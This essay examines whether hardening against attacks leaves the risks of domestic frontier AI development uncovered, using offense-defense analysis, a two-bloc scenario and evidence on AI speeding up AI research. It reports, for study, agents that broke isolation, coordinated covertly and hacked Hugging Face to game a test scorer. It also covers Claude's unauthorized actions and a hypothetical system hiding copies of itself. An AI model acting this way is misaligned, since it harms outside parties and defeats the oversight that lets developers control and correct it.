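# AI development at home in a world of strong defenses: the risk that hardening leaves open

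## What hardening protects, and the terms needed to discuss it

Hardening means making likely targets of attack harder to damage or seize. For example, a utility might patch the software that runs its power grid, or a company that makes DNA to order might check each order against known pathogens before shipping it. Neither step requires anyone to agree on who may build artificial intelligence, or how. That is much of hardening's appeal to people who expect AI to make attacks easier. The hope is that if enough targets become hard enough to attack, many states and companies can own powerful AI without any of them being able to overpower the rest.

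Hardening protects against attacks from outside, but it does not limit what a state or company trains on its own soil. A developer there might produce a system far more capable than its neighbors' systems, and might also produce a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Whether a hardened world would still need limits on AI development depends first on what hardening protects against and how well.

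### Four domains

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, drew up the best-known list of what to harden. He split defense into four domains: computer networks, information, biology and physical infrastructure. He separated networks from information by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Nearly everyone agrees that a person emptying a stranger's digital wallet is a thief, but people agree much less often on which political post is a lie.

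For networks, one of his examples is the security chip inside a phone. The chip runs its own small operating system, which can stay protected after an intruder has taken over the rest of the device. An intruder who once needed one flaw now needs two, and the second has to be in a much smaller body of code, which has fewer mistakes to find. This kind of hardening also happens across whole economies. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* that by early December 2026 the US government and eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption that should withstand quantum computers. A spy who has learned to break the older codes would have to start again or steal the keys some other way.

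In biology, the simplest measure is clean indoor air. An outbreak grows only while each case infects, on average, more than one other person. If a pathogen would infect three people per case in a stuffy room, the outbreak dies out once filters, ventilation and masks together prevent more than two thirds of those infections. Someone planning a deliberate epidemic would then need a more contagious pathogen, which takes more skill and laboratory time. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, imagined a pandemic in 2042 that dies out this way. In the story, air filtering has already slowed the virus, so it is enough that 60 percent of people put on a mask when a pocket air tester beeps and stay home when they test positive. The story is an illustration and is not based on an epidemiological model.

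Community Notes, a feature of the social network X (formerly Twitter), does a similar job for information. Users write corrections to other people's posts, and the software displays those that win approval across the political spectrum, which may not be the most popular ones. A propagandist with ten thousand fake accounts on one side of a dispute therefore gains little unless some of them can pass as the other side.

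Physical hardening often reduces what an attacker gains without making the attack harder to carry out. Starlink, a satellite internet service, has helped keep Ukraine online during the war, so cutting a cable no longer cuts off a town. Buterin also expects that most deaths in a nuclear war would come from broken supply chains rather than from the blast and radiation. Local sources of food and power would reduce those deaths.

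He gives no figures for how much any of these measures adds to an attacker's costs. It is easy to argue that each one raises them, but the size of the increase is mostly a guess.

### Defensive acceleration

Buterin calls his program "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, though he also lets the "d" stand for decentralized, democratic and differential. The name plays on "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants nearly every kind of technology to arrive sooner. Buterin would speed up only technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack, and that do not hand control to a small group. Favoring defensive technologies is an older idea from the effective altruism movement, which calls it differential technology development, but the distrust of central control sets d/acc apart.

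Buterin's case for it starts from political history. When attack is easy, people need a protector, and one strong enough to keep them safe is also strong enough to rule them. Easy defense lets them do without one. His example is Switzerland, which leaves much power to its cantons, settles major questions by referendum, and has survived dangerous neighbors partly because of its mountains. He would like technology to give other places the kind of protection the Alps gave the Swiss.

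Central authorities can also be the source of the danger. In the 2025 essay, Buterin gives the example of Covid, where governments funded the risky virus research that may have started the pandemic and the World Health Organization was slow to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. In 2023 he also ran nine small online polls asking whether respondents would rather see one body get advanced AI ten years before everyone else or see everyone wait ten years. The candidates for this monopoly included a corporation, a government and a multinational body. People who answer an Ethereum founder's polls are not a representative sample of the public, but a majority chose delay whichever body he named, by at least two to one in seven of the nine polls.

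The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that building all these defenses might take decades, while some AI researchers expected systems as capable as people within about three years and far more capable ones three years after that. In his January 2025 essay, he therefore discusses what to do if defense is not enough and gives two answers in order of preference.

Under the first measure, liability, people harmed by an AI system could sue its users, the firms that offer it as a service, or its developers. Buterin would also consider holding owners liable for any equipment that an AI hijacks in the course of causing a catastrophe, which would give every operator of a data center or biology laboratory a reason to harden it. He concedes that lawsuits do not reach militaries, which he thinks are the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI (AI that far surpasses human abilities).

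If liability looked too weak, Buterin would want to be able to impose a "soft pause" that cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment. Compute is the hardware, and the number of operations, that developers use to train and run AI systems. Industrial AI hardware would carry a chip that lets it keep running only if it receives three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so no government could quietly exempt its army. The soft pause is a form of development restraint, which covers any limit on how fast, how far or by what methods AI capabilities advance. The random inspections that he suggests to back it up are a form of verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping to an agreed limit.

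Buterin calls both measures temporary stopgaps. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today. A pause on hardware can also leave an overhang, meaning stored-up compute or unused methods that would let capabilities jump if someone broke the limit. Still, his position has shifted somewhat since the 2023 essay, which did not call for any specific way of slowing anything. Francis (2026) reported in *Crypto Bubble Check* that in November 2026 Buterin backed slowing the race to build AI data centers.

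Another objection is that the AI systems building the defenses might withhold them. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, ends in one version with a misaligned superintelligence killing most or all of humanity, and Buterin replied that better defenses made this far from certain. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, answers that in the scenario AI systems would develop the defensive technology, and the best of those systems have formed a coalition. They could fail to deliver any defense that stood in their way. This objection applies only if people leave the work to systems they cannot check. People can design air filters without a superintelligence, though they might need one to rewrite all the world's software.

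### The offense-defense balance

Arguments about hardening rely on a measure from military studies. The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defensive spending, and the simplest way to write it is as a ratio:

balance = attacker's cost ÷ defender's cost

Suppose a port spends $10 million guarding its cargo computers, and a criminal gang would have to spend $30 million to break in. The balance is 3, which favors defense. A break-in would bring $20 million in ransom, so the gang stays away. Then a new AI tool finds software flaws so quickly that the same break-in costs $5 million. The balance falls to 0.5, and the gang would make a $15 million profit, even though the port's defenses haven't changed.

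A favorable ratio does not make a target safe from everyone. At a balance of 3, an attacker with $40 million to spend still gets past $10 million of defense. A gang would lose money on such an attack, but a state that wanted the port out of action before a war might think it cheap. Hardening aims for a defense-dominant world, in which defending is so much cheaper than attacking that no actor expects to gain by attacking. Whether that condition holds depends on budgets and motives as well as on the ratio.

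The political scientist Robert Jervis proposed the concept in 1978 to explain when states go to war, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) credits Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann with an early formal version in 1998. Soldiers have a rule of thumb that an invading army needs about three times as many troops as the defender. But many people believe attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict, though scholars have debated this for decades.

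Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that a single balance is worth defining. Some writers use the term to mean the likelihood of attack, while others mean money, damage, or one state's power to coerce another. These measures can give different results. Cyberattacks have cost a great deal of money, but their military effects have been more limited. Even the financial measure is uncertain, since published estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by a factor of about a million. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers, nine that it favors defenders, and 48 further claims about its character, then asked how AI would change each one. The answers were too mixed to support an overall conclusion.

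The balance between offense and defense varies between domains as well as within them. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe compared several military technologies in 2019 and found that the effect of rising investment varied widely between them, with missiles probably favoring the attacker. The 2023 paper adds that an excellent AI model for predicting proteins may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity, and warns that AI may increase that advantage. It adds that attackers can use defensive tools too, since software that finds flaws for defenders to patch will also find them for intruders.

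Defenders have also bought less protection than they could. A favorable balance assumes that the defender pays for protection, and as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out, an attacker who spends something will have the advantage over a defender who spends nothing, however favorable the balance.

Air filters and security chips are worth having whatever the balance between offense and defense is elsewhere, but these points do weaken the larger promise of a defense-dominant world. An attacker chooses the domain, so a country with excellent networks and no defense against engineered disease remains vulnerable to biological attack. To be defense-dominant, a world must favor defense against every serious kind of attack at once. A claim about the balance means little until it specifies the attack, the target and the two parties.

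### Many powers or one

Buterin wants a world of many powers, none able to conquer the others. The main alternative is for a single actor to get far enough ahead to end the danger for everybody. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage". Buterin discusses a version called the "pivotal act", in which someone builds an AI that acts once, rearranging the world so that humans stay in charge and defense is easier from then on. That goal is close to his own, but he objects that nobody seems to trust any institution to carry out the act.

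The dispute resumed in November 2026 over "Plan C", which the writer Scott Alexander had defended. Under Plan C, the AI companies that take misalignment most seriously race to build up a lead, pause among themselves just before reaching dangerous superintelligence, use the time gained to make one system safe, and release it just before their rivals catch up. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that this amounts to openly racing for dominance, because every racer believes it is the good side. Alexander answered that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). Both men prefer an agreement to a race but differ over what to do without one. In that case, Buterin would spread defensive AI tools widely enough that no organization holds a decisive advantage, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed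 AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026).

Yet in 2023 Buterin himself judged that a world in which many developers own superintelligent systems of similar strength would be unstable. His reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research faster. The strongest system might pull ahead quickly, and he saw no force that would restore the balance once AIs were more powerful than people.

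### Blocs A and B

Two hypothetical blocs, A and B, can illustrate what hardening does and does not settle. Each is a group of allied states with its own AI companies and chips. Each has a defended territory, the area it governs and protects, where outsiders can act only with its consent or by fighting. A company's guarded data center is a small defended territory.

Both blocs have hardened thoroughly. In every domain, an attack on either one would cost about three times what the defense costs, and their budgets are about equal. Neither bloc attacks, because neither expects to gain by it. No treaty covers AI, and each bloc is free to train any AI it likes at home.

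Both also carry on frontier development, meaning training and research meant to produce AI systems more capable than any that exist. At the start their best systems are about equal. Suppose A's researchers then find a better training method and keep it secret. If B would need nine months to match A's best system, A has a capability lead of nine months. (With more than two players, the lead is the gap between one developer's best system and the best available to everyone else, in months or in performance.)

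The new system might do what A's government wants, in which case B has to worry about A. If it is misaligned instead, A's own population is exposed first, because the system is already inside A's defenses.

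## Why hardening does not reach development at home

Bloc B can spend as much as it likes on patches, air filters and spare power stations, and none of that spending affects what A's researchers train next. The argument that hardening leaves this gap runs as follows:

1. Hardening makes attacks less likely to succeed. It does not stop anyone from making a dangerous AI system.
2. Defenders build against the level of capability they expect attackers to have.
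3. A developer working at home can pass that level.
4. No outside defender has authority to act inside the developer's territory.
5. So danger can grow in a place where no defense operates.

If the premises are true, they show that danger can grow this way, not that it will. Most of them are true only in a somewhat narrower form.

### Attacks and the systems behind them

Hardening has some influence on what people make. An AI system that can design a pathogen is less dangerous when DNA companies screen their orders, because screening makes it harder to turn the design into a physical pathogen. A government that expects its attacks to fail also has less reason to pay for a system built for attack. But developers train frontier systems mostly for other purposes. A model that can find flaws in a rival's power grid can also write software and do research, and companies would want it even if every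 power grid were secure.

Hardening therefore mostly limits harm after someone has made the system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats defensive acceleration as one hope for a future where governments regulate AI only lightly. Good defenses would limit the harm from misuse or from a system nobody controls. The paper is pessimistic about this approach because the defenses would have to work in every relevant domain and block every weapon of mass destruction, though it allows that they might avert some of the risks.

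Hardening measures such as air filters cannot investigate threats. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, objects to the priorities behind the approach. It expresses doubt that defensive technologies will do much to restrain great powers, and argues that people who worry about catastrophes have neglected the political institutions that investigate and neutralize threats.

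### What defenders expect

A bank that hires people to try to break into its network learns how well the network withstands those people. That test offers little reassurance if next year's intruders find flaws ten times as fast. Some defenses depend less on predicting how capable attackers will be. A filter catches a virus particle regardless of who designed the virus. Engineers can use formal verification to prove mathematically that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw, and the proof holds however clever the intruder is. An attacker can still look for a different kind of flaw, or for a building without filters.

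Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, estimated the offense-defense balance in each domain for a contest between an AI capable of taking over the world and an obedient AI built to stop it. They rate biology today as strongly favoring offense and networks as moderately favoring it, and they call the other domains unclear or dependent on context. Much of the uncertainty is about speed, such as whether health authorities can detect a new pathogen as fast as someone can create it, or how soon defenders adopt a new tool. The ratings are the judgments of two forum writers, who call them speculative. Still, a jump in capability could undo a defense that works only while the defender is quicker.

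Developers already have systems that most outsiders cannot study. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in an April 2026 assessment of its own risks that its staff relied heavily on Claude Mythos Preview for coding and generating data. The model was then the company's most capable, and only certain customers could use it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement.

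Defenders might be able to handle a small gap between secret and public systems by building in a safety margin, as engineers do with bridges. But B has to choose its margin without seeing A's best system, and how quickly A could exceed that margin depends on the pace of research inside A.

### Who may act inside the territory

The premise about authority is too strong when applied to companies, because the government of the country where a company has its data center can pass laws about it, send inspectors, or close it. The premise is much closer to the truth between states, since state B's laws and police have no force in state A.

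B might hope that its own AI systems could deal with a dangerous one abroad. In an EA Forum post first published on the Existential Risk Observatory's website, Otto and SammyDMartin examined what the law would allow such systems to do. They point out that an AI that obeys its owners has to keep to the law, because its owners do, while a misaligned one can break into servers and copy itself onto them, or hire people with stolen money. The lawful system has some advantages, such as legitimate funds, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities.

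Otto and SammyDMartin then list five legal forms that a defensive AI could take. For the two blocs, they would work out roughly like this:

| Legal form | What it could do for B | What limits it inside A |
|---|---|---|
| AI security company | Defend its clients' systems against clear attackers | It has few legal options outside its clients' own servers |
| AI police | Use wider powers on B's territory once an AI breaks the law | A lies outside its jurisdiction |
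| AI army | Act abroad, under the law of war | A may treat what it does as an act of war |
| AI security service | Act in secret, at home or abroad, possibly outside local law | If A discovers the operation, the conflict could escalate |
| AI sovereign | Carry out the functions of B's government, within B's constitution | B's constitution gives it no authority over A |

Only the army and the security service could reach A's data centers, and using either could start the war that hardening was supposed to make pointless.

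The law can also prevent defenders from acting at home. If an AI could gain power legally, for example by persuading people, an AI police force would never have grounds to act. Stopping a system also depends heavily on its owner. A company that realizes its system has gone wrong can invite others in to stop it, but one that wants its system to take over, or sincerely believes it is safe, will refuse to let them in.

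The premise describes only present arrangements, since governments can change laws, and A and B could sign a treaty that admits each other's inspectors. Otto and SammyDMartin doubt that looser rules for defensive AI would be easy to pass, and warn that such rules could be dangerous. They also point out that political support is already enough to block an AI project before the system is used. Without that support, nobody can legally block it, even with a powerful, obedient AI.

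In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that well-behaved AGIs (artificial general intelligences, roughly AIs that can do most of the mental work people can) would often fail to stop bad ones. An AI-written abstract of the essay gives four reasons: attack may be easier than defense, people may not trust the good AGIs, the good AGIs may lack resources, and an adequate defense may require preventing bad AGIs in the first place.

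Trust affects how well B can defend itself. Suppose B owns a system that it believes to be obedient. If officials insist on approving each of its moves, it will fight slowly. If they let it act alone, they are risking the country on the system's obedience, which they cannot check. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a related result with a mathematical model of when an AGI would choose to fight people for control. The choice depends on how heavily the AGI weighs the future, how likely people are to shut it down, and how damaging a fight would be. In the model, people who suspect that the AGI might turn on them have reason to strike first, even if it never wanted a conflict, so B could end up switching off its best defender.

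According to the abstract, better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society are all unlikely to solve the problem. The remaining options are extreme: forcibly preventing the creation of every AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that do not accept human correction, or building a vast defensive system after an AGI has caused a catastrophe. The abstract describes the chance of any of these as low.

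Byrnes's four reasons are good grounds for doubting that well-behaved AIs would reliably win. They give less support to the claim that only extreme measures remain, because a government might change how much it trusts a defensive system, and how much hardware it gives that system, after a bad scare.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a real case tested part of the argument. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and each was supposed to work in isolation. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

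Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and a researcher from the safety organization Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and set up an unauthorized message board. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data.

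The motive seems to have been a test score. The test's designers estimate that about 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken in the way the instructions require, and many of the agents on the board had one of these impossible tasks. They looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The break-in was unnecessary because they had already worked out answers that would have passed, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they got them.

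In their written reasoning, the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task. When it began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90 percent of them joined in anyway. To get information for the others, some took risks that would probably make them fail their own tasks.

About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release, so Hugging Face could not have tested its defenses against that model beforehand. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, after many of the runs had ended, but it had no way to shut down the agents themselves. By OpenAI's account, agents went on compromising OpenAI's own systems between then and July 19.

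OpenAI invited the outsiders who investigated the source. It agreed on the questions with them, chose the dates they could examine, and had the right to remove any non-public information from their report. They wrote that, apart from redactions they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the *Brief independent investigation* called these terms extremely restrictive and suggested that the law should force companies to admit investigators after serious incidents.

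The numbers are approximate. The investigators had six days to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had supplied the other 5 percent of the agents, for much of the reading. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

The incident shows that dangerous behavior can begin inside a developer's systems without the developer intending it, and reach outsiders before the developer stops it. It shows much less about whether such a system could defeat a hardened world, because the agents were trying to pass a test rather than gain power, and Hugging Face is not a hardened bloc. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. This is a personal worry, but he has access to unreleased systems. One of the investigators, writing in a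 personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

Anthropic has had milder cases. In October it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, with minimal harm (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the Philadelphia police learned of a false murder tip from Claude only when Anthropic told them nearly twelve weeks later.

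### Three routes to harm

Suppose A's new system is dangerous. The harm could reach B in several ways, and hardening works much better against some of them than others.

The system might act beyond its developer's computers, as the OpenAI agents did. Otto and SammyDMartin call a large version of this a "blitz", in which a system not yet far beyond human ability attacks during its development or soon after, perhaps because it expects its developers to replace it. For B, this is an attack from outside, which B has prepared for.

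B still has to hold every domain where a single defeat would lose everything. If there are five such domains and B has a 95 percent chance of holding each, its chance of holding all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. Several layers of defense within a domain would improve those odds. Three layers that each stop 70 percent of attacks let through 0.3³, or less than 3 percent. But that calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, and an intruder clever enough to get past one may well get past the next. B also cannot switch the system off, so it has to keep holding every one of these domains until somebody in A does.

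A patient system might take control of A first. It would hide its aims and gather money and factories while companies and ministries came to depend on it, and it would act openly only when people could no longer stop it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why it might seek control. Many kinds of power, including military power, are zero-sum, and people would use theirs to correct or disable a misaligned system, so the system has a reason to take that power away. A's defenses against foreigners would hardly slow it down, since A's own officials would have given it the passwords.

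Otto and SammyDMartin tell a story about an imaginary system of this kind, LogiCore-7. After it passes its safety tests and is deployed, it hides copies of itself in secondary systems and exploits small flaws to get into the control systems of partners' warehouses. One team notices odd network traffic, another notices that the system is using too much computing power, and people isolate it in time. They succeed because the people watching had access to those networks, and B has no such access in A.

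If nobody in A notices, the system inherits A's defenses. If A has spent $100 billion on them, then at the balance of 3 that both blocs have, B would have to spend about $300 billion to break through, even if it only wanted to free A's population. On this route hardening makes things worse, because the defenses A built to keep invaders out now protect the system that has taken over.

Or the system might do exactly what its owner wants. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that this has its own catastrophic risks, because an obedient AGI that could dominate humanity would give that ability to whoever controlled it, and that it is doubtful anyone could be trusted with so much power. B's defenses would still work against an ordinary attack, but A might have ways to dominate B without attacking. The danger might not be limited to A, either. Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*,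 expects that if developers learn to make AGIs obedient and nobody then prevents others from building them, the number of AGIs able to improve themselves will keep growing.

B may not be able to tell an obedient system across the border from a misaligned one that is biding its time, so a cautious government in B would prepare for both.

### Careful developers, secure labs and better defenses

Developers have their own reasons to be careful, since a system that goes wrong can hurt them first. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both took precautions, which included slowing some releases, offering some models to selected partners first, and pausing some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that watches for models trying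 aggressively to escape a test. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Neither company stopped, however. A developer acting in its own interest can have reason to take more risk than everyone else would accept. Imagine a company worth $1 trillion that expects to earn $20 billion from a new system with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The world's expected loss is $100 billion, five times the gain. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is $10 billion and the project looks profitable. Liability of the kind Buterin proposes would make the company pay for more of the damage, but only until it went bankrupt.

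Competition makes this worse, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not. For that reason, Amodei wants companies to agree on limits, but he concedes that some forms of agreement would be legally difficult without government support. A government that fears a foreign rival has a similar reason to hurry.

Some hardening does take place inside laboratories. If A's developer guards its models well, neither a criminal gang nor B can steal one. That removes a real danger, but it does not restrain a system that the developer's own staff have put to work. Containing such a system is a separate task, and developers are not yet reliable at it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their testing environments, and that researchers did not expect better security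 alone to prevent more incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Good protection against theft also has a drawback for B, because A's lead will probably last longer if B cannot copy A's model.

The best reason for optimism is that defenders improve too. The tools that make A's system dangerous can also find B's software flaws before an intruder does, or detect a new disease sooner. If B gets tools nearly as good as A's within weeks, it may never fall far behind.

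This works better in some domains than in others. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* points out that defenders cannot count on having the better model in a field where AI already performs nearly as well as possible. The outcome then depends on whether the capability itself favors attack or defense. Defenders could do well in software, since a program has a limited number of flaws and its owner can fix them, but their prospects are worse in biology, where poisons can outpace cures.

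B could also train a stronger system of its own to run its defenses, but that would also be frontier development on B's soil, with its own chance of producing a misaligned system. If B instead waits for A's methods to spread, it avoids that risk, but its defenses will be out of date in the meantime.

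## How far ahead one developer could get

If B relies on methods that spread from A, B's defenses will lag by roughly A's capability lead. A lead opens when one developer finds a better method, buys more hardware or hires better researchers, and it usually closes as others copy what worked. Recursive self-improvement could change this, because a developer whose AI speeds up its research benefits before anyone else.

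### What AI does in AI research

A new model starts with ideas, such as a different way of grading a model's practice answers. Researchers write code to try an idea on a small model, run the experiment, and decide from the results whether to use the idea in the next large training run. This process becomes a feedback loop when the model from that run helps with the same work on its successor.

In June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, according to company figures reported by Tom's Hardware. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview could make the code run about 52 times as fast as the original.

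Models can also reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. On CORE-Bench, which tests this skill, success rates rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the highest the test can measure fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

It is harder to say how much all this speeds up research. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put the figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with this result, which assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before.

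Models are weaker at deciding what to work on. Developers train them partly by rewarding them for solving problems, which works best when a computer can check the answer. A computer can't quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

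### When the loop speeds up

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much each new model accelerates research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose A's first new model takes 12 months to build and doubles the speed of research. If the next model takes 1.5 times as much work, A finishes it in 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months. If that model doubles the speed again and the one after it takes another 1.5 times as much work, A finishes the third in less than 7 months.

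But if each model takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. Progress slows even though AI doubles the speed of research each time, because the easy ideas are gone. In July, METR highlighted a paper that models whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself, a question economists also ask about growth.

People can hold the loop back too. As Claude wrote more code, Anthropic found that its engineers could not review it fast enough, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company compared this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up one part of a process:

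overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how much faster it gets. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only twice as fast. For a larger speedup, AI has to take over review, planning or some other part of the remaining half.

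Experiments also need chips. An AI can write a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but they have to wait for hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor includes work by AI and compute means the chips that run experiments. With ten times the labor and no extra chips, progress is about 3.5 times as fast. With ten times as much of both, it is ten times as fast, so a developer that is short of chips gets much less out of the same AI researchers.

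### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at this loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment and gave it data from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews. The team also saw internal records on training, hardware, headcount and AI use, as well as test scores for unreleased models. METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

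This access was limited. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models itself. METR did learn the date each model became available to most employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

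The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about the benchmarks gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

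When METR added other developers' models, the estimate dropped to 1.4. Perhaps Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or perhaps its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Epoch AI has also found acceleration on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. The speedup may be smaller in other fields.

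METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now tried many more.

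In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff also said that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave this little weight, and people often misjudge their own speed. But even a large speedup in individual work would be consistent with the finding that models were improving only twice as fast.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how both could be true. Capabilities come from both better methods and larger training runs, so if training runs grow at the old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Better methods need both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to increase by a factor of four to nine, the square of that speedup. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra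 works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the evidence that Anthropic removed.

Tadepalli objects that this gives AI too much credit. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has good reason to buy more chips to test them. If Anthropic's research hardware grew in step with its AI's contribution, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. The compute used to test ideas is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out, which produces the finished model. The objection is plausible, but it assumes that Anthropic did expand its research hardware that way. It also implies that A could not build a large lead on clever software alone.

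Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, the company said it was protecting confidential details that could help competitors move faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers where something important was missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Readers therefore have to take much of the case on trust, including the analysis of what might slow the loop down. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

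Outside reviewers have already caught things that Anthropic's own accounts missed. In May, METR (2026) criticized the company's February risk report, which relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

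By then, Anthropic had begun to publish more about its research. In September, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a snapshot of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. The first measure tracks the loop in which AI helps develop AI. The last shows whether chips are going to research or to other uses, such as serving customers. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down, and it plans to let several outside organizations monitor them from inside the company.

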